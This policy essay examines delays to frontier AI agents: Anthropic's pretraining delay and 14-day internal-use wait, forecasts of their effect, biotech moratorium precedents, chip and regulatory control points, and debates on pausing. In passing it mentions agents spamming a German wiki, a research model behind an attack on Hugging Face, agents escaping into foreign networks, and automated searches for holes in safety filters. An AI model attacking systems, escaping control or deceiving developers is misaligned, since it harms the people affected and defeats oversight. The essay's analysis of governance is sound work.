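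Anthropic already has a way to measure part of this. It used to rely heavily on bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find ways past its filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system meant to find weaknesses in the filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the bounty participants combined. Anthropic compared the system with bounties on its biological-weapons filters that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. The weaknesses still have to be fixed once they are found, but a measurable goal makes it easier to end a release pause for the right reason.

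The last measure restricts Anthropic's internal use of its own models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that whenever the company finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait gives staff time to look for faults before the model helps build its successor. Amodei calls it an experiment and wants the law to require a longer wait.

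OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. The essay proposes shared safety standards and limits on how far AI may surpass people, but also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Supporting a rule that would bind everyone is a much smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than delaying its own next model would be. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically implies that Altman is himself in a position to do something about it.

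### How six weeks can shrink to three days

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's measures. In their simulations, delaying pretraining by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The waiting period achieves more if developers keep to it. The forecasters looked at two milestones. One is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers, so that AI research no longer needs people. The other is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

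| Waiting period | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3½ to 5 months |

A six-week delay to one training run achieves little because the rest of the research continues. Suppose the delayed model would make Anthropic's research 10% faster. Without it, the company works at its old speed for 42 days and falls behind by 4.2 days' worth of work, which it can do in 3.8 days once it has the model. If it had stopped all research, it would have lost the full 42 days.

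The loss may be even smaller, because researchers can use the delay to improve their methods and run other experiments on the idle chips. The run that starts in January may then produce a better model than the November run would have.

By the same arithmetic, a 14-day wait for a model that makes research 10% faster sets research back by only 1.3 days. But the wait applies again to each later model, and the setback grows as models become more useful to researchers. If a new model would double the speed of research, a 14-day wait sets research back by a week. Repeated short waits can therefore postpone the milestones by more than a single longer delay.

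Simple examples like these leave out most of what the forecasters simulate, and their own results are uncertain too.

Each figure is the median of a wide range. Lifland assumed that the longer waiting period would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier, so smaller improvements could still be used in research immediately.

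The benefit also depends on which developers wait. If Anthropic keeps a model out of its research for 14 days while OpenAI immediately uses an equally good one, the world's first fully automated AI research could happen at OpenAI on nearly the same date as it would have without Anthropic's delay.

The estimate of two to three days refers to systems much more dangerous than today's, not to the next Claude model. That model will probably arrive around six weeks later than planned. If it had a serious fault of its own, the delay would postpone the harm by up to six weeks, which is a useful amount of time for someone testing a holiday agent.

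This helps to explain why Amodei and his critics judge the same delay differently. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because he compares it with the short leads that American companies have over one another. Lifland compares it with the many years he thinks researchers need to make superintelligent AI safe. He still calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique before anyone needs a longer wait.

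### Did the companies gain from waiting?

Some critics suspect that the delays served the companies' own interests. In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, points out that OpenAI was then short of computing power because of heavy use of Astra, and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company short of computing power gives up less by slowing training, since it can use the chips to serve paying customers. The timing doesn't prove that this was Altman's motive.

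Anthropic's announcement came 11 days after its stock-market debut, which had raised $81 billion. Its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. This is weak evidence that investors did not expect the delay to weaken Anthropic's position, since the price would more likely have fallen if they had. The rise reflects only one morning's trading, and investors may have been reacting to rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which Nolan reports had circulated over the weekend.

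A reader of StanislavKrym's post on the announcement asked how anyone could rule out "safety-washing". The reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next six weeks on later stages of their training anyway, so it would give up almost nothing by delaying. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick, and a third pointed to the staff transfers as a real sacrifice. The transfers are the better answer, because a company gives up a lot when it moves senior people off its main product, whatever its training schedule.

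Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says it doesn't always. By reading the company's internal plans, an embedded evaluator could settle the narrower question of whether this delay changed the training schedule.

### Who decides when to wait?

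A company can end even a sincere delay whenever it chooses. Barez welcomed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, but told the Science Media Centre that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He called for independent oversight. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see", and wants governments to set enforceable limits.

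Other critics object to Anthropic's whole approach. Nolan reports that in November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement saying that the company was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers have also broken with Anthropic in recent months, and some argue that it has pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors.

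The statement came out before Amodei announced the delays, so it doesn't assess them. His waiting period partly answers those researchers, because it slows the use of each model to build the next. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November for a ban on AI that improves itself, and the waiting period falls far short of that. Amodei considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

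The companies largely agree with their critics about who should decide. In June, before any of these delays, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. Two months later, OpenAI paused its own training without a government request.

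## Could precedent, law or agreement make a delay hold for everyone?

A developer that delays its own agent can't make its rivals wait. Biologists face the same problem, because when some of them want to postpone an experiment, others can usually already do it. Three times since 1974, biologists or their governments have tried to make everyone wait.

### Three delays in biology

By 1974, biologists could cut a gene out of one organism and insert it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried about the bacterium they usually put the genes into, *E. coli*, because it lives in the human gut. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere, in a letter in *Science*, to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

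Nobody could enforce the request, but researchers complied, and no clear breach is known. The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stronger precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

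Biologists learned little about the danger during those seven months. They used the time to agree on precautions, such as using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The reassuring evidence came later, from work done under the new rules. In the late 1970s, for example, NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that it was far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The NIH then relaxed its guidelines.

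The best-known breach of those guidelines came in 1977, when several laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified, then destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version.

The second delay came from the United States government, which in October 2014 stopped new funding for experiments likely to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. Such work is often called gain-of-function research. Federal laboratories had several accidents that summer, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to anthrax. The pause halted 21 projects, though the NIH later let 10 of them continue. It ended after 38 months, in December 2017, when officials began reviewing each risky proposal before funding it.

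During the funding pause, consultants wrote a risk assessment of more than a thousand pages, and a government advisory board concluded that only a small share of this research needed extra oversight. The consultants also found that records of laboratory accidents were too poor to support a confident estimate of the absolute risk. The pause did not bind laboratories that had other sources of money, so they could continue without violating it. Its scope was also open to dispute. In 2016 the NIH accepted that some bat coronavirus work it was helping to fund in Wuhan, China, fell outside the pause, but critics have since argued that the pause covered it.

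The third restraint concerned editing human embryos in ways their descendants would inherit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington, co-hosted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed to it. They left researchers free to edit embryos in the laboratory. Some of that research later showed that editing can remove an entire chromosome, which is a good reason to have waited.

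The restraint held for almost three years. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to resist HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans and hadn't publicly warned about them. A third edited child was born the next year, and a Chinese court then sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. But other scientists did not rush to copy him. China tightened its criminal law, and Berg joined a group of scientists calling for a formal global moratorium.

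### How agents compare

The comparison below is rough, especially in its counts of how many parties could have defected.

| What someone wants to delay | Cost of defecting | Parties able to defect | Chance that others notice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | A laboratory's ordinary budget | Dozens of laboratories | High, once the results are published | Scientific credit |
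| Gain-of-function research | A grant and a secure laboratory | Dozens of laboratories | High for federal grants, lower elsewhere | Scientific credit |
| Edited babies | A fertility clinic and some skilled staff | Hundreds of teams | Low until somebody talks | Fame, and possibly prison |
| Frontier agents | Many millions of dollars, plus years of research | Fewer than ten companies | High for general release, low for internal use | Billions of dollars and faster research |
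| Agents on open-weight models | A few dollars | Millions of people | Very low | Small for most users, large for a criminal |

Frontier agents look easier to delay than any of the biology cases because they cost more to build and fewer groups build them. Berg had to persuade scientists at dozens of universities, while a delay of frontier agents would require persuading the heads of a small number of developers.

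The incentive to break a delay is much stronger for AI agents than it was for the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research. A biologist who ignored that pause stood to gain a publication, which a journal could refuse, and would have lost the respect of colleagues. A company that releases an agent early gets paying customers whatever its rivals think of it. Commercial incentives may also have contributed to the 1977 breach, which happened while laboratories were competing over insulin, a product that people wanted to sell.

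He Jiankui's experiment also became known partly because he wanted to publicize it. A company that breaks a promise about using agents internally, or a criminal who runs an agent on a downloaded model, has good reason to hide it.

Sharpe argues that AGI isn't inevitable and cites restraint on biological weapons, nuclear testing and human cloning, though he concedes that such analogies are imperfect. The biological weapons precedent is the most worrying, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to build them. The treaty still made them disreputable and kept most countries from building them, but it had no inspections to catch cheating.

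### Where someone could impose a delay

There are at least five places where a government or a company could hold agents back.

| Point of control | Who can act there | What they can delay | Does it reach a hobbyist with an open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Governments, through a handful of manufacturers | Training of new models | Only if the hobbyist needs chips that are hard to get |
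| Training runs | Governments and owners of data centres | New models, open-weight ones included | No, since the model already exists |
| Hosted models | The developer, or a government that can give it orders | Release and continued use | No |
| Published parameters | The developer before publication, and download sites afterwards | Future open-weight models | No, once the hobbyist has a copy |
| Businesses that deploy agents or deal with them | Banks, shops, employers and their regulators | Widespread use | Partly, when the agent needs an account or a payment |

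Access to chips limits which models a hobbyist can run. A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2, takes up 500 gigabytes even if each parameter is stored in half a byte. The best graphics cards for home computers hold about 32 gigabytes, so a hobbyist would need 16 of them. Most people who want to run such a model therefore rent chips from a cloud company, which can ask who they are and cut them off. But smaller models can run on a laptop, and they keep getting better.

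Large training runs are easier to find. A run of 10²⁵ calculations would occupy about 2,900 chips for 100 days if each chip did 400 trillion useful calculations a second, as assumed earlier. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for American law, would make the largest developers test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to an agency with power to act on them. According to The Decoder, it would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

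Any such threshold can miss capable models because catching up takes less computing than leading. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 while using too little computing to cross the threshold. A government could lower the threshold as methods improve, but it would then have to watch many more companies, each needing fewer chips.

Businesses have the best chance of restraining a hobbyist's agent, though only when it tries to act. A bank can refuse payments that no human has confirmed, and a shop can block automated orders, whichever model is behind them. These measures do little against an agent that writes malware or breaks into computers, because it doesn't need an account with the victim.

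### Rules already in force

The European Union's AI Act regulates agents partly through the models they run on and partly through what they do, and has no separate rules for them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the parameters from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add others. Publishing the parameters doesn't exempt a model in this class. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

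Whether stricter rules apply depends on the agent's task. An agent that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan counts as high-risk, and a person must be able to oversee and stop it. The holiday agent doesn't count as high-risk. These duties, the part of the law most relevant to agents, were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

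Two exemptions limit what the Act can do here. Somebody who runs an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a hobbyist, has no duties as its user. The Act also largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not have covered the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The European code of practice for these models sets deadlines for reporting some harms: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach and ten for a death. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

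California's definition of a reportable incident leaves out many non-fatal incidents that would be useful as warnings. It mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The agents that filled a German wiki with messages hurt nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report them.

Writing a better definition is hard. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, nobody had settled which incidents companies must report. An agency could start with a crude rule, such as requiring companies to report any unauthorised access by an agent to another organisation's computers, and accept that some reports will be trivial.

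### What Amodei wants Congress to pass

The United States has no equivalent federal law. In November, Amodei proposed five principles for one, which Stanton (2026) summarises in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

1. Developers assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models, and the government can block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
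3. Embedded evaluators get access close to that of an employee.
4. A speed limit stops AI from improving itself without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block matters most for delay because it covers training and internal use as well as commercial release, so it would address risks that a delay to general release would not. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls for a government able to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, but warns against overly broad powers. Amodei would require a defined administrative process, so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret.

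Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature. OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra without telling outsiders what standard it had used, but a regulator would have to publish its standard and defend it in court.

Requiring a test before release doesn't guarantee that it will be finished in time. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a proposal under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If developers submitted 12 models in a quarter and CAISI had enough staff to evaluate only 8, the other four could be released without a completed evaluation once the deadline passed.

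The fourth principle would probably be a legal waiting period. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to help build its successors, and an agency could extend this period substantially. Unlike Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, the law would also bind OpenAI. But a company might get around it by making ten small improvements, none of them "significant" by itself. Outsiders also can't see how a company uses its models internally, so someone such as an embedded evaluator would have to check.

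For the fifth principle, Amodei suggests blocking models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that a company may use for AI research. If a company had 100,000 chips and used 60,000 of them for research, a 20% cap would leave 20,000 for research, and experiments that used to take four months would take a year.

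A cap has the great advantage that inspectors can count chips without having to agree on whether a model is safe. But the company could get around it by buying another 100,000 chips, which would raise its research allowance to 40,000, or by finding methods that need fewer calculations. Inspectors would also need trustworthy records of every job, because the same chip can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon.

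### Will the law arrive in time?

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei was already calling for mandatory tests in June, when he said President Trump's executive order on AI should go further. He also complained that legislation moves very slowly. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was still a proposal in July.

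The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Democrats will try to regulate AI but that the administration will veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so the Democrats would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen that inaction hurts them.

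The AI Futures Project claims that the US government could require American companies to slow down today, "with essentially no further preparation". One reader replied that no law lets anyone do this, and that the legislative process is too slow for the timelines under discussion. An agency could write such a rule only under a statute that Congress has already passed, and a company with billions at stake would surely challenge it in court. The reader's objection seems right for a general slowdown, but it is weaker for chip exports, which existing law already lets the president restrict.

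States can act sooner. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei opposes a broad federal ban on state AI laws and wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Differing state laws would be a nuisance for developers, but companies rarely train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state could in practice set the rule for the whole country.

Companies could also agree among themselves to a delay, but competition law is an obstacle because rivals that agree to keep a product off the market look a lot like a cartel. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A government could provide that support by exempting safety agreements from competition law, which would be a much smaller step than regulating the models directly.

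### What companies and countries have signed

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole process.

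The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The accord does not require companies to wait. It could still help enforce a later delay, because an outside auditor who already checks a company's controls could also check whether it observes a waiting period.

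A few days earlier, Xi Jinping had visited Washington. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, prints both governments' statements. They match almost word for word, except that the American statement uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI". *Urgent* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the same account.

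The incident channel is useful because if an American company's agents escape into Chinese networks, the Chinese government needs to know quickly that this isn't an attack. But the channel doesn't commit either country to preventing such incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks. The same week, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for cooperation on safety*, 2026).

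The United States also introduced new curbs on AI chips around the time of the summit, which analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see as a test of the improved relations.

Smaller groups have made slightly stronger written commitments. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, and an agreement to delay frontier agents would need all four.

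American politicians are also worried about open-weight models, though mainly because the best ones are Chinese. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese models, such as Airbnb and DoorDash. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the chairs want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. The ban would show that governments can control agents through the businesses that deploy them, but more American open models would mean more models that nobody can withdraw after release.

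### Should everyone stop?

Amodei objects to a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and because he expects great benefits from the technology and believes developers can make it safely. He would slow down at home and protect the American lead by keeping chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access to data centres from China, guarding the parameters of American models and cracking down on distillation. Mowshowitz names three chip-control bills that Amodei supports, and supports them too, from what he knows of them.

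Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause would provide time and show China that the Americans are serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accepts that it may be good to start with domestic regulation.

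Export controls might extend the American lead enough to provide the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. But no one claims the United States is ahead by the many years Lifland thinks necessary, so on his view the delay has to include China.

In a reply to Sharpe's essay, Carl Shulman, who devised the race model with Armstrong and Bostrom, made the strongest case against pausing alone. He argued that a pause by the leading country narrows its lead, leaving it less room to slow down later, when slowing down would do more good. He supports international agreements and government power over AI companies, but he compares a unilateral pause to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China keep theirs.

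Another reader, Larks, suggested three ways in which a pause might not make the race closer. The other country might get so far ahead that it could be careful. It might feel less hurried and pause too. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models. Shulman thought the first two unlikely and saw some truth in the third, but expected the gap to close anyway.

Simple arithmetic supports him on the third. If China is nine months behind and progresses half as fast without American models to copy, it catches up after 18 months instead of nine. That doubles the time available for study, but the American lead still disappears.

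Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, doubts that there is a coordination problem. Extinction would kill the people who build AI along with everyone else, and the benefits of AI would also be widely shared. He thinks developers move fast because they believe the risk is worth taking, and that their critics disagree with them about facts. If he is right, better evidence of danger would slow developers down without a treaty.

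But in the race model, the risk of a shared disaster doesn't stop teams from cutting corners unless enmity between them is low. Barnett in effect assumes it is low, which is hard to reconcile with how American and Chinese leaders talk about AI, or with the fortunes investors expect from particular companies. His argument also doesn't cover an agent that harms only other people's customers.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks that treating a pause as unrealistic makes it less likely. She also thinks campaigners should ask for everything they want before they start to bargain. Shulman replied that the full demand should then be an agreement between states, with companies regulated to match. He warned against intermediate goals that make a global deal slightly more likely but leave everyone much worse off if the deal fails.

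Lifland's opening pause is an intermediate goal of this kind, and the longer the talks last, the more of the American lead it could use up. If the lead is nine months and the talks collapse after three, American companies resume with a lead of at least six months. If the talks take nine months, the lead could be gone. New START, a nuclear treaty between two countries with four decades of experience in arms control, took about a year to negotiate.
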